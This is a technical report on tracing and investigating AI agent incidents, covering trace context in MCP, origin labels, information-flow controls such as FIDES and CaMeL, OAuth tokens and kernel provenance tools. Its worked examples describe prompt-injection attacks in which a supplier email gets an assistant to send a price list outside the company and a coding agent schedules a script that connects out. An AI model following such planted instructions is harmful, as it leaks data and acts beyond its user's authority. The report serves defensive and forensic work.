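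Some developers were already passing trace context between Model Context Protocol clients and servers before the specification covered it. The proposal to document the practice warned that implementations might otherwise choose different names for the same field. If a client wrote `traceparent` and a server looked for `io.modelcontextprotocol.traceparent`, the trace would break even though both supported tracing.

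The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), reserves the names `traceparent`, `tracestate` and `baggage`. It does not require clients to include them, but any values present must follow the W3C formats. According to the release candidate announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), full support lets a trace follow a tool call from the application through the client and server to the services the server uses. The same release deprecated MCP's own logging feature and recommended OpenTelemetry for structured records.

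Trace context also matters more in the July 2026 version. Earlier versions let a server issue a session ID, which the client then sent in a header with every request. Model Context Protocol (2026) removed that header so that any copy of a server could handle any request. One conversation can now leave records on several machines without a protocol-level session ID to connect them.

A server that needs to keep state between calls can create an identifier, such as a `basket_id`, and have the model include it as an argument in later calls. Investigators can use this identifier as a *join key*, a value used to match records in two logs, but only if the logs include tool arguments, which OpenTelemetry omits by default. Because the model supplies the argument, an injected instruction could make it supply a different identifier.

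MCP request IDs are poor substitutes for trace IDs. A request ID only has to differ from those of the sender's other unanswered requests, so a client can reuse it after receiving a response. Two clients can also both number their first request 1.

If a tool needs the user to approve something during a call, the server returns a request for input and the client repeats the original call with the answer attached. Different copies of the server may handle the two calls. Unless both calls carry the same trace ID or are linked, the approval and the approved action can end up in separate traces.

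Software support varies. MCP's Ruby development kit preserves the trace fields, but Model Context Protocol's *Server Context* leaves developers to connect them to a tracing system. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, adds trace context to outgoing tool calls. On the receiving side, its code covers only servers in the same process and has to modify private parts of version 1 of MCP's Python package. Version 2 passes the context on by itself.

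Some teams choose not to connect their traces. Langfuse, a monitoring vendor, describes separate client and server traces as useful when different teams manage the two sides. This keeps each team's records simpler, but an investigator then needs another join key to match one team's records to the other's.

Trace context also has to pass between agents. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, works over HTTP and can use the standard `traceparent` header, as its guidance for business users recommends. Both agents can also log A2A's task IDs and context IDs, which group related work but do not identify the span in which the first agent delegated the task.

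Another standard, the Agent Client Protocol, connects applications such as code editors to coding agents. A proposal for this protocol adopts MCP's `_meta` field for the same purpose. According to the proposal, at least one client already uses the field to send a request ID, and without a documented convention developers have to agree on names case by case.

### Where traces break

A trace most often breaks at a boundary between components, where one of them generates a new identifier. A tool written before the company adopted tracing may generate its own ID for every request, as the tool in tianpan.co's example did. The company can fix this without rewriting the tool by having the gateway in front of it log the incoming trace ID and the tool's ID on one line. An investigator can also search for root spans, which have no parent, in places where no task should begin. An internal email tool,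 for instance, should rarely have one.

An agent may put a job in a queue and finish its own task, and another program may process the job an hour later. The original connection has closed by then, so the agent has to store the trace context with the job. If a worker takes 100 jobs at once, its span needs 100 links, one for each job. In October 2026, OpenTelemetry's naming conventions for databases were stable but those for queues were still experimental, according to its preview of new tracing software for Java (OpenTelemetry, 2026).

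Third-party tools may ignore the header or record the trace ID in a system that the customer cannot search. The customer still has the span for its own side of the call, with the time, duration and result. If the supplier kept the ID, the customer can ask for the matching records. Otherwise, the two companies have to match their records by something else, such as a message number or a file hash.

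Parallel *sub-agents*, which work on parts of a task for a main agent, can all have the same parent span. Problems usually arise in the program that starts them. Tracing libraries track the current span while a program runs, but if the program starts a new thread or process without copying that information, the sub-agent's work begins a new trace. A coding agent that launches commands must also pass the context to each new process. It can use environment variables, which are settings that a process receives when it starts, but OpenTelemetry was still asking for help to stabilise this method in 2026.

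Monitoring products can display the resulting traces together. IDM's *AI Workflows Get New Visibility from Honeycomb* describes a timeline from the vendor Honeycomb that shows several agents and traces in one view, including handoffs between agents. Such a view depends on a value that connects the traces.

Suppose an agent saves an instruction in March and uses it in May. To connect the two events, the memory store can keep the March span's identifiers with the instruction, and the May span can link to the March span. The company also has to retain the March trace. If it samples 10% of traces and makes independent decisions in March and May, it will have both traces for only 1% of such pairs. It could keep every trace that includes a write to long-term memory, but it would have to pay for more storage.

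An outsider can also forge the header. Trace context has no signature, so a public service cannot verify from `traceparent` alone who created it. An attacker who sends the same trace ID with thousands of unrelated requests can merge them into one useless tree. An attacker who learns a real trace ID can attach false activity to someone else's task. If services follow the caller's sampling decision, clearing the sampled flag may stop them from recording the attack, and setting it on every request could fill the company's storage.

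To prevent this, a public gateway can start its own trace, make its own sampling decision and store the incoming identifier as a link. A genuine partner's request will then span two traces, but investigators can still connect them. They should be equally cautious about names in Model Context Protocol (MCP) messages because, according to the protocol's documentation, clients and servers report their own names and versions, which MCP does not verify.

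### The price-list attack with identifiers

Suppose Dana's company has solved these problems and keeps every trace. The records of the attack could then contain the following identifiers, shortened here for readability:

| Component | Trace | Span | Parent | Details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mail gateway | `19d0` | `07` | none | `msg=4471 from=northway` |
| User interface | `5b8e` | `a1` | none | `turn=u31 user=dana` |
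| Agent runtime | `5b8e` | `b2` | `a1` | `task=answer_question` |
| Retrieval service | `5b8e` | `c3` | `b2` | `results=msg4471,pricelist07` |
| Model service | `5b8e` | `d4` | `b2` | `response=m302 finish=tool_call` |
| Tool gateway | `5b8e` | `e5` | `b2` | `call=t57 tool=send_email` |
| Outbound mail | `5b8e` | `f6` | `e5` | `mail=o9005 to=external file_hash=7be1c4` |

An investigator who starts with the outgoing message can follow its parents from `f6` to `e5`, `b2` and `a1`, which is Dana's question. She no longer has to choose among 80 calls, and she can trace the message to Dana even though every employee's messages leave through the same account. Northway's email has a different trace ID because it arrived 12 minutes before Dana's question, but the retrieval span records the email's message number, which connects the two traces.

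The tree does not show which input caused the tool call. The parent of `e5` is the runtime because the runtime carried out the call. If the company kept the model's response, call number `t57` would show that the model requested the call in response `m302`. The model had already received Dana's question, Northway's email, the price list, the system instructions and the tool descriptions. In Lamport's terms, all of these inputs happened before the call, and any of them could have affected it.

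The trace would have the same shape on the morning of the joint bid, so the investigator would still need the text of Dana's request to rule Dana out as the cause. Several other possible causes would remain. If the runtime had stored the full input, the investigator could read it and find the suspicious passage in Northway's message. To search for such cases automatically, the company would also need to label each piece of content with its source and authority.

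The number of possible causes grows as an agent works. If an agent makes 200 sequential calls and includes every result in its later inputs, any of 199 earlier results could have influenced the last call. Adding more spans would not show which ones did, because the model processes them together in a single call and the span describes that call as a whole.

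## Origin labels for content and authority

From the trace of the price-list attack, an investigator can list the few inputs that could have led to the outgoing email. To narrow the list, she needs to know where each input came from and, separately, whose authority the assistant was using when it acted. Northway did send the incoming email, but a supplier has no right to order files from the company's assistant. Dana has that right, but she only asked a question. *AGATE* checks origin and authority separately, because permission to read a value does not include permission to send it to someone else.

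An *origin label* records both facts when content or a request enters the system. Later components may add to the label but not rewrite it. An opinion article in Infosecurity Magazine, prompted by the agent incidents of 2026, calls for similar records of where each input came from, when the agent retrieved it, which agent used it and whether it entered memory. It also calls for recording whether the input influenced a decision, which is much harder to do.

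### What a label contains and who writes it

Seven fields are enough for the price-list case. The values here are made up.

| Field | Northway's email | Dana's request |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Mail gateway, `msg=4471`, `from=northway` | Chat interface, `turn=u31` |
| Time of entry | 09:02:11 | 09:14:01 |
| Content hash | `c41f0a` | `82be77` |
| Trust class | Untrusted | Trusted |
| Principal (the person whose authority it carries) | None | Dana |
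| Permitted purpose | Reference only; Dana and Northway may read it | Answer Northway's question about the order |
| Issuer's signature | Mail gateway's | Chat interface's |

The trust class determines whether the content may direct the agent, regardless of its accuracy, so a correct invoice from Northway would still be untrusted. The hash ties the label to one exact text, which prevents anyone from moving a "trusted" label to a different document. The signature covers all the other fields, and any component with the issuer's public key can check that nobody has changed them. The signature cannot reveal that someone deleted a whole label, which is one reason to keep labels in a hash-chained log.

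The component that first receives the content should write the label, because it has evidence that later components lack. The mail gateway checked Northway's sender address, and the chat interface has a record of Dana's login. One item can also need several labels. An email, for example, can need one for the sender's address, which a mail server can often authenticate, and another for the body, which could contain anything.

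The model must not write or change labels, because a planted sentence such as "Dana has approved this" could cause it to mark the email as trusted. *APPA* (2026), a design for controlling agents, assumes that the model may propose any tool call. Ordinary code outside the model holds the labels and checks each call, so the model "cannot manufacture authorization". The Infosecurity Magazine article similarly recommends that a policy layer make and record each authorisation decision, along with the policy version, the relevant inputs and any human approval.

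### How labels combine

When a component produces something new from labelled content, the result needs a label too. The usual rule comes from *information-flow control*, a branch of computer security that restricts where data may go, and Dorothy Denning set out its mathematical basis in 1976. If *z* comes from *x* and *y*, then

ℓ(*z*) = ℓ(*x*) ⊔ ℓ(*y*),

where ℓ is the label and ⊔, called the *join*, is the least restrictive label that respects both inputs. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it to three kinds of label:

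- **Trust.** Trusted joined with untrusted gives untrusted.
- **Readers.** If A, B and C may read *x*, and B, C and D may read *y*, only B and C may read the result.
- **Writers.** If A, B and C could have written *x*, and B, C and D could have written *y*, then any of the four could have contributed to the result.

Before each tool call, the runtime compares these labels with a policy. Costa and colleagues describe two policies that cover most cases. The *trusted action* policy allows the agent to take a consequential action only if nothing untrusted influenced the decision. The *permitted flow* policy allows it to send data only to people who are permitted to read it.

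In the price-list attack, the model's input contains Dana's request, which anyone may read; Northway's email, which Dana and Northway may read; and the price list, which Dana and her colleagues may read. The joined label marks the input as untrusted and Dana as its only permitted reader. Sending the price list to an outside address would violate both policies, so the runtime can block the call without judging what the email means.

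### Why labels spread too far

A model processes its whole input together, so it is safest to assume that every part of the input influenced every part of the output. After the agent reads one untrusted email, the join rule therefore marks all its later decisions as untrusted.

Origin labels can also block legitimate requests, as in the joint bid. Northway's email contains nothing harmful that morning, but it is still labeled untrusted, so the runtime stops the assistant from sending the price list even though Dana asked for it.

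An agent's input becomes more likely to include untrusted data as the agent reads more items. If each item independently has a 1 in 20 chance of being untrusted, the chance that the input is still entirely trusted is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, after ten items. It falls to 8% after 50 items and 0.6% after 100. Researchers call the resulting buildup of labels *label creep* or *label explosion*. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) describes an end state in which every piece of data carries every label.

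A company can avoid blocking legitimate work by using labels only in its logs, but label creep still makes the labels less useful to investigators. A label that lists 199 possible sources for a tool call does little to explain it, though investigators can still rule out any source not on the list if the labelling was complete.

Better system design can slow label creep. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) used a simulator to vary the number of agents, the connections between them and each agent's tools. Some features of this structure predicted the loss of usefulness, with a rank correlation of up to 0.96. But no arrangement prevented the loss entirely, and the paper concludes that systems also need controlled ways to relax labels. Because the results are simulated, they are better evidence of which design choices matter than of how much usefulness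 a real agent would lose.

### FIDES and CaMeL

FIDES, a system from Costa and colleagues at Microsoft, keeps untrusted text away from the model that makes decisions. It builds on the *dual LLM* pattern, which the programmer Simon Willison proposed in 2023. In this pattern, an isolated model that cannot call tools reads the untrusted content, so the main model can call tools without seeing it.

When a tool returns something whose label would make the main model's input more restricted, the FIDES runtime stores it in a variable and gives the main model only the variable's name. On the morning of the joint bid, the main model would receive a name such as `#email_0.body` instead of Northway's text. It could still call the email tool to send the price list to Northway, and the trusted action policy would allow the call because the model's decision depends only on Dana's request.

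On the morning of the attack, the main model would pass the email and the order record to the isolated model with an instruction to write a reply. The isolated model might follow the planted passage, but it has no email tool. Its reply would go into another variable with an untrusted label, and the main model would send that variable to Northway without reading it.

Under this arrangement, if the isolated model also receives the price list, the passage could make that model copy the prices into the reply. The trusted action policy would accept the call, because the main model decided to send a reply for a legitimate reason. The permitted flow policy would block the call, because Northway may not read the prices. But a company that enforced this policy on every message would also block the joint bid until Dana approved it.

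Some tasks require the main model to learn something from untrusted content. FIDES can have the isolated model answer a question about the content in a fixed form, such as yes or no for whether an email requests a meeting. A yes or no has little room for a planted instruction, so a policy can let it influence an action. The main model can also open a variable and read the full text, but everything it does afterwards is untrusted.

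Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated workplaces and 36 attacker goals. In tests with GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent without label checks. Without these checks, 21 succeeded against FIDES because its main model could still open variables. With label checks, neither agent carried out an attack that violated the policies. AgentDojo's scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES, but the researchers examined them and judged that none had actually succeeded.

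The checks therefore provided the security, and hiding untrusted text recovered some of the lost usefulness. This table gives the percentage of tasks completed when there was no attack. Each mean is a simple average of the four rows.

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
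| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |
| Mean | 84.3 | 41.9 | 50.0 |

FIDES with checks completed about 34 percentage points fewer tasks than the unprotected agent. Most of that loss remained when the checks were switched off and no actions were blocked. FIDES then averaged only 60.6%, partly because GPT-4o confused variable names and made unnecessary calls. The reasoning model o1 handled variables better and raised the travel score from 41% to 68%.

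Other failures were intentional, because many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy is designed to prevent. The file has the same label whether its instructions came from the user's accountant or an attacker.

The security result also depended on labels chosen with knowledge of the attacks. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it, but a company has no list of future attacks. Their guarantee also covers only direct flows of data, so an attacker who can observe which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may still infer something confidential. Preventing this would require banning almost every externally visible action after the agent had read anything confidential, which they considered too restrictive.

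Google DeepMind's CaMeL, also from 2025, separates the two models more strictly. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), CaMeL's main model writes a plan from the user's request alone. An interpreter then carries out the plan, tracks where each value came from and checks a policy before every tool call. If a planted instruction changes a recipient's address in a document, the interpreter still records that document as the source of the new address.

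*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out that CaMeL's plan cannot depend on what the tools return. This makes it hard to handle a request such as "do everything on my to-do list", where the list determines the steps. Reports differ on how much CaMeL reduces task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all AgentDojo attacks with comparable task performance, while Kolluri and colleagues put the loss from FIDES, CaMeL and similar defences at up to 30% of task completion. CaMeL also needs someone to write suitable policies. Without them, it still separates the models but does not check the flow of data, according to *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026).

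### Later attempts to recover usefulness

Kolluri and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, argue that the earlier comparisons were unfair to label checks. In those tests, a task counted as failed if a protected agent needed human approval, but the unprotected agent could act freely. In practice, companies often require approval for every consequential action by an unprotected agent. Under that requirement, an unprotected agent using o3-mini completed 24.3% of AgentDojo tasks without asking for approval. Adding label checks raised this to 35.5%, because the agent could skip approval when the labels showed an action was safe. With FIDES, the agent completed 50.1% of tasks without asking.

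The researchers then built PRUDENTIA, a version of FIDES in which the main model knows the policies and plans around them. It completed 59.1% of tasks without human help. With o4-mini, it needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 versus 36.8 across the benchmark) but completed slightly fewer tasks overall, 73.2% compared with 75.7%.

Part of the saving came from *endorsement*, in which a person marks untrusted content as trusted. If an email lists ten jobs, the user can approve the email once instead of approving each job separately. The experiments assumed that people would always catch an attack, but real users who see many such prompts may approve them without reading. For an investigation, the label should keep the email's original "untrusted" entry and add the name of the person who endorsed it and the time.

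Another approach is to estimate which inputs influenced an output. Costa and colleagues mention a method that looks for the messages that affected a model's response, then generates the response again from those messages alone. The new response can carry a less restrictive label because the other messages weren't used to generate it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests labels that record how much information an output carries about each input.

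*Sightline* (2026) tested an estimator of this kind on an agent running the small model Qwen3-8B. It removed 50.0% of the unnecessary labels, with misses in 3.9% of task runs. That may be too many misses for a system that blocks attacks, but an investigator could use the estimate to decide which sources to examine first. The log should keep the full list too, because an estimate that wrongly dropped Northway's email would point her away from the cause.

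### Recording whose authority an agent uses

The trust label on Dana's request must stay linked to the actions the assistant takes for her. Component logs often record only the assistant's account or only Dana's.

OAuth, the standard that many applications use to grant limited access to an account, has a mechanism for recording both. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, RFC 8693, January 2020) defines how a service can exchange a token for a new one that suits the next service. A token here is a small set of statements, called *claims*, about who may do what, usually signed by the issuer.

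Jones and colleagues distinguish two ways for the assistant to act for Dana. Under *impersonation*, the new token identifies only Dana, and the mail server cannot tell that a program was involved. Under *delegation*, the token identifies Dana as the subject and uses an `act` claim, short for "actor", to identify the program acting for her. One `act` claim can contain another:

```
{
  "aud": "outbound-mail",
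  "sub": "dana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "tool-gateway",
    "act": { "sub": "assistant" }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor is the current one, so this token shows the tool gateway acting for Dana after a request from the assistant. The mail server must consider only Dana and the tool gateway when it decides whether to allow the call. Earlier actors, such as the assistant, are mainly useful for audits and investigations.

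RFC 8693 does not require authorisation servers to include actors, and it leaves much of the detail to each implementation. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) note in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* that the RFC has no common rules for preserving or validating the chain of actors over several exchanges, and they propose six ways to do so. McGuinness (2026) makes a similar complaint about agents that work across organisations in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*. Both documents are individual proposals, not standards.

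Even a complete chain of actors would be the same for the attack and the joint bid, because Dana's assistant was acting for Dana on both mornings and the chain does not include what she asked for.

### Transaction tokens

A *transaction token* adds the purpose of the request. Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman (2026), in *Transaction Tokens*, describe a signed token that carries the same context through every component that works on a request:

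1. Dana's request arrives at the company's public endpoint with her ordinary credentials.
2. The endpoint sends the credentials and details of the request to a transaction token service.
3. The service decides what the request permits and issues a signed token.
4. Each component checks the signature, the expiry time and the company to which the token applies, then passes the token on unchanged.

The tokens for Dana's two mornings could contain these claims:

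| Claim | Meaning | Attack | Joint bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| `txn` | Unique ID of the transaction | `tx81` | `tx96` |
| `sub` | Person or program it is for | Dana | Dana |
| `scope` | Permitted purpose | `supplier.reply` | `supplier.send_file` |
| `tctx` | Details that must not change | Order 5512, to Northway | `pricelist07`, to Northway |
| `req_wl` | Component that requested the token | Chat interface | Chat interface |

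During the attack, the tool gateway would receive a call to send a file to an unknown address, but the token accompanying the call would permit only a reply to Northway. The gateway could refuse the call. Even if it only logged the mismatch, an investigator could tell the two mornings apart without reading Dana's messages. The planted passage cannot alter the token, because the service issued it before the assistant retrieved the email.

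The difficult step is turning Dana's sentence into a scope. In Tulshibagwale and colleagues' example, an order to buy 100 Microsoft shares, the application already has the action and the quantity in separate fields. An agent's user types free text, which a program has to interpret. If that program is a model, it should receive only Dana's request. The draft leaves authorisation rules to each company, and a company that gave every request the scope `assistant.use` would learn nothing from the tokens.

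Transaction tokens also suit short requests better than long agent tasks, since they normally last for minutes at most. The service may replace an unexpired token, but the replacement cannot widen the permitted actions or change the transaction ID, subject or company. The `txn` value therefore remains a reliable join key if a long task uses several tokens. Another draft, IETF's *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (2026), covers agents specifically.

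Components must not log a complete token, because someone who read the log could reuse the token. They may log either its hash, which investigators can match with the token service's records, or its contents without the signature. The contents are easy to read, but without the signature a company cannot later prove that the token service issued them. The tokens are valid only inside one *trust domain*, a group of systems under common security rules. When a request leaves the domain, the draft recommends a separate OAuth method for carrying identity and authority across.

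The specification is still a draft. Version 11 appeared on 30 July 2026. By November, the working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, had reached consensus on it and was waiting for a write-up. The group planned to submit it to the IETF's steering group in December.

### Where labels fail

A content hash identifies only an exact text, so it no longer matches if the assistant rewrites the price list as a paragraph. *AGATE*'s tests include a similar bypass, in which an agent rewrote a tool's parameters. The join rule still labels the paragraph correctly because it uses the labels of the model's inputs, regardless of wording. But it works only if every step goes through software that applies the rule. If the assistant runs a command that copies the price list to a new file, the runtime may lose the label, so some systems keep labels in the operating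 system's kernel.

An assistant might summarise a week of correspondence and save the summary to memory. If the memory store keeps no labels, Northway's instruction can return in a later session as one of the assistant's own notes, with no sign that it came from outside. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep data between requests, saves the labels with the data. An isolated model's output inherits the combined label of its inputs, so an attacker cannot use a summary to turn untrusted text into trusted text. This also increases label creep, because one supplier's email makes the whole summary untrusted. Separate notes for each source would limit this, but they would be less useful as a summary.

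Labels can be wrong from the moment content enters the system. If Dana pastes Northway's email into the chat, the interface will label the text as hers. FIDES and CaMeL both treat the user's messages and the tools as trustworthy, so they would not protect her. A data field can also be mislabelled. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. FIDES had labelled the amounts as trusted and the descriptions as untrusted. The agent saw a large amount, decided it was suspicious and changed the password without reading the description. This broke no policy, but anyone who sends a payment chooses the amount, so an outsider could have triggered the change through a "trusted" field.

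A valid signature shows which component wrote a label and that nobody has altered it since, but the label may still be too vague to help an investigator. If the retrieval service labels every result "source: company search", each signature will be valid, but the investigator won't know which documents came from suppliers. The mail gateway's label is more specific because it identifies Northway's account as the sender. It would be just as valid if a thief had taken over the account, though, because the gateway has no evidence about who typed the email.

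## Tracing an agent's effects through the operating system

Labels help only while content stays inside software that applies them. An agent that can run commands and write files can cause effects that appear later, in a program with no connection to the agent's runtime.

Suppose an engineer asks a coding agent at 10:00 to tidy up a project. The agent reads a web page with a planted instruction, writes a short script, adds an entry to the machine's schedule to run it an hour later, and exits. At 11:00 the scheduler, a system program that has been running since the machine started, reads the entry and runs the script, which connects to an outside server.

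| Time | Agent's trace | Operating-system records |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | The engineer's request, the model's responses and the tool calls | A process wrote two files |
| 11:00 | Nothing | The scheduler started a program, which opened a connection |

The agent's trace contains the request but ends before the harm, which appears in the operating-system records. Those records list the scheduler as the parent of the process that caused the harm, and they don't include the request. Wong and Chen call this separation the *semantic-runtime observability gap*. Trace context can't close it here because the agent never sends the scheduler a request that could carry the identifiers, so only the two files connect the trace to the operating-system records.

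The *kernel*, the core of an operating system, controls access to processes, files and network connections. Programs must use *system calls* to get this access, so the kernel is a good place to record what an agent's commands did, even if the programs' developers added no logging.

### Matching requests to effects with AgentSight

*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that records both an agent's exchanges with its model and its activity in the operating system, without any change to the agent. The tool uses eBPF, a Linux feature that lets an administrator run small, automatically checked programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur. Some of its probes attach to the encryption library and copy the messages the agent sends to the model before they are encrypted, and the replies after they are decrypted. Others record new processes, opened files and network connections,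 but only for the agent and its descendant processes.

AgentSight then uses three signals to match a model response to later system events:

- **Ancestry:** the agent started the process, directly or through other processes.
- **Time:** the event came shortly after the response, within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
- **Arguments:** a file name, web address or command in the response also appears in the system call.

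A second language model reads the matched events and judges whether they fit the agent's task. In one test, an agent had to build a program whose instructions led the agent to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent then sent a system file to an outside server. AgentSight captured 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model judged that the actions did not fit the task. AgentSight slowed the agent by an average of 2.9% across three programming tasks, each run three times. Zheng and colleagues did not report how often the matching was wrong.

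AgentSight could not connect the scheduled job to the request. The scheduler is not a descendant of the agent, and the one-hour delay exceeds the longest matching window of half a second. The script's file name might match, but AgentSight discards events from outside the agent's process tree before it compares arguments.

Matching can produce a wrong link even within the time window. Wong and Chen's ExecWeave links a command to a process only if exactly one recorded process matches. In their tests, it correctly made no link when several processes matched. But when they removed the true process from the record and left one similar process, ExecWeave could link the command to the similar one.

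Tools that check the machine at intervals can miss short-lived processes. ExecWeave's portable collector caught 18 of 30 processes that lasted about 16 milliseconds when it checked every 20 milliseconds, and none when it checked every 500 milliseconds. A single match is therefore weak evidence if the collector could have missed the real process.

### BackTracker and dependency explosion

Investigators traced effects through files long before AI agents came into use. BackTracker, which Samuel King and Peter Chen presented in 2003, records system calls and works backwards from something suspicious, such as an altered file. It treats a process as dependent on the process that created it and the files it read, and a file as dependent on the processes that wrote to it.

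In the scheduled-job example, BackTracker would start with the outgoing connection and find the program that opened it. The scheduler started that program, which ran code from the script. An earlier record shows that the agent's process wrote the script. BackTracker can link these events despite the one-hour gap because it follows the file and uses time only to rule out events that happened too late to have contributed. For instance, a change to the script at 11:05 could not have caused a connection at 11:00.

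King and Chen tried BackTracker on machines they had left open to attackers. One day's log contained 155,344 objects (processes, files and file names) and about 1.2 million events. Working back from an altered login program reduced this to 5,281 objects, still too many to examine by hand. Filters left 24 objects and 28 events, which showed how the attacker got in. Some filters ignored files that almost every session reads and writes, such as the command history, because these files linked each session to all earlier ones. Such a filter can also remove a real step in an attack.

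BackTracker was an early example of *whole-system provenance*, which records how processes, files and connections across a machine affect one another. According to Wong and Chen, PASS later built provenance into storage, Hi-Fi then captured it in the Linux kernel, and CamFlow made the capture configurable.

These systems all have to deal with *dependency explosion*, in which nearly everything becomes linked to everything else. If a process reads 200 inputs and then writes 50 files, each file could depend on every input, which gives 10,000 possible links. *High Accuracy Attack Provenance via Binary-based Execution Partition* (Lee, Zhang and Xu) describes a user who opened a malicious link from an email. The browser had 225 network connections by the time an investigator looked. Any of them could have supplied the harmful file, and choosing the one closest in time would have pointed to Google.

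Lee and colleagues divided each long-running program into units, one for each pass through the loop that handles incoming events. They also recorded when one unit passed data to another. This reduced the links in the example from 354 to 23 and kept the path from the email to the harmful program. All 94 long-running programs they studied had such loops, and the extra recording slowed programs by less than 1.4%. Units would help less with an agent, because each new model input often includes earlier tool results.

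Other methods keep the same records but try to discard the less relevant links. *Morse*, a system reviewed in *After the Breach* (2024), weakens labels as data moves away from its source. Another, ProvDetector, examines a sample of paths through the graph. The survey *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020) considers finer-grained recording a more fundamental solution, because such methods depend on assumptions about attackers. Some assume that an attack involves unusual events or that the attacker acts as soon as possible. The scheduled job breaks the second assumption by waiting an hour. Dependency explosion remains a problem. *SherAgent* (2026) found that existing investigation tools still kept many irrelevant processes and files.

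### How AgentLoupe follows a model interaction

BackTracker could lead an investigator to the agent's process, but that process may have handled dozens of requests. Bao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentLoupe*, describe a tool that labels system events with the model interaction behind them. It applies label propagation inside the kernel, using a number called a *chain identifier*. In the scheduled-job example, it would work like this:

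1. **Recognise the interaction.** AgentLoupe reads the agent's messages from the encryption library, as AgentSight does. The direction separates requests from responses, and keywords near the start of a message show that it belongs to a model interaction.
2. **Assign an identifier.** The engineer's prompt starts chain 41, say. AgentLoupe attaches this number to the thread (a line of execution within a process) that sent the prompt and to its encrypted connection.
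3. **Pass it to new processes.** If the agent starts a command, the new process inherits 41.
4. **Store it with files.** When the agent writes the script and the schedule entry, AgentLoupe associates 41 with each file's *inode*, the kernel's record of a file. An hour later the scheduler opens the schedule and receives 41, as does the process that it starts to run the script.
5. **Store it with sockets.** A *socket* is a program's end of a network connection. The script's connection receives 41, and a process that receives data through a labelled socket can receive the label too.
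6. **Start a new chain for the next independent prompt.** If the engineer then asks about something else, AgentLoupe assigns a new number. If the process was already carrying an older label, perhaps from a file it had read, AgentLoupe records a link between the two chains without merging them.

An investigator who looks up the 11:00 connection finds chain 41, which also contains the 10:00 request. The new chains limit dependency explosion because later requests don't all join the first chain. AgentLoupe also stops an older label from replacing a newer one and blocks labels from other sessions, but it logs these rejected transfers so investigators can still find the connection.

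The rules can still link unrelated activity. Once the scheduler has read the agent's entry, it also gets the label for chain 41, and unrelated jobs that it starts later could inherit that label. Users can make labels expire or exclude noisy sources, but an expiry time of less than an hour could lose the link to the scheduled job.

### What the tests measured

Bao and colleagues measured AgentLoupe's cost with the coding agent Claude Code on a four-core Linux machine. They ran three workloads and reported the average time over five runs of each:

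| Workload | No tool | AgentSight | AgentLoupe without passing labels | Full AgentLoupe | Overhead of full AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a code repository | 167.14 s | 174.70 s | 169.97 s | 174.65 s | 4.5% |
| Writing code | 100.40 s | 102.90 s | 103.49 s | 108.40 s | 8.0% |
| Compiling source code | 23.00 s | 23.40 s | 22.97 s | 24.78 s | 7.7% |

Passing labels accounted for almost all of the slowdown in compilation, which makes many system calls. The differences are small enough for ordinary variation to affect them. Compilation was slightly faster when AgentLoupe recorded without passing labels than when no tool was used. Bao and colleagues note that network delays and the number of model calls also vary between runs.

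The first of two case studies involved a scheduled job like the one above, and AgentLoupe linked the later network connection to the session that had created the job. The trace had 165 log entries and five model interactions, all in one chain, so an investigator would still have to work out which interaction produced the script.

In the second case, an agent wrote a harmful instruction into a project file that coding agents read for guidance. Later, in a separate session, an agent given an ordinary request read the file and ran a harmless test command. AgentLoupe linked the two sessions through the file. This would help trace an instruction that an agent saves in March and follows in May, provided the label survived and the memory was a file on the same machine.

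The case studies show that the method can work, but Bao and colleagues did not measure how often it makes false links or misses real ones. They also did not run AgentSight on either case, but argue from its design that it would fail. Their argument agrees with Zheng and colleagues' description of the process tree and time window.

Another system provides some evidence that labels can be followed through files. In *Agent-Warden*, Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026) had an agent write and rename a file that an unrelated program then read. Each of Agent-Warden's two versions recovered the whole path in all 30 of its runs on each of two machines. The system slowed a demanding test by 0.2% to 3.5%.

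Agent-Warden does not read prompts, so it can connect the file to the agent but not to a particular request. It also links a parent process to whatever its child did, even if the parent never used the child's output. Agent-Warden keeps its file labels in kernel memory, so restarting the machine erases them, and the kernel may discard them earlier if memory runs short. AgentLoupe also keeps its labels in kernel memory, and Bao and colleagues do not describe a way to restore them after a restart.

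### Recording in the application or in the kernel

Application records can link an action to a user's request, while kernel records may show only that a process wrote a file. Reading the model's messages partly connects the file write to the request, but if two agents share a process, the kernel records may not show which agent took which action.

Kernel records cover programs that nobody instrumented, but only on one machine. If an agent calls a tool on another organization's server, the local kernel records the connection but not what the tool does. Kernel records would add little to the price-list investigation unless the company also monitored the machines that handled the email.

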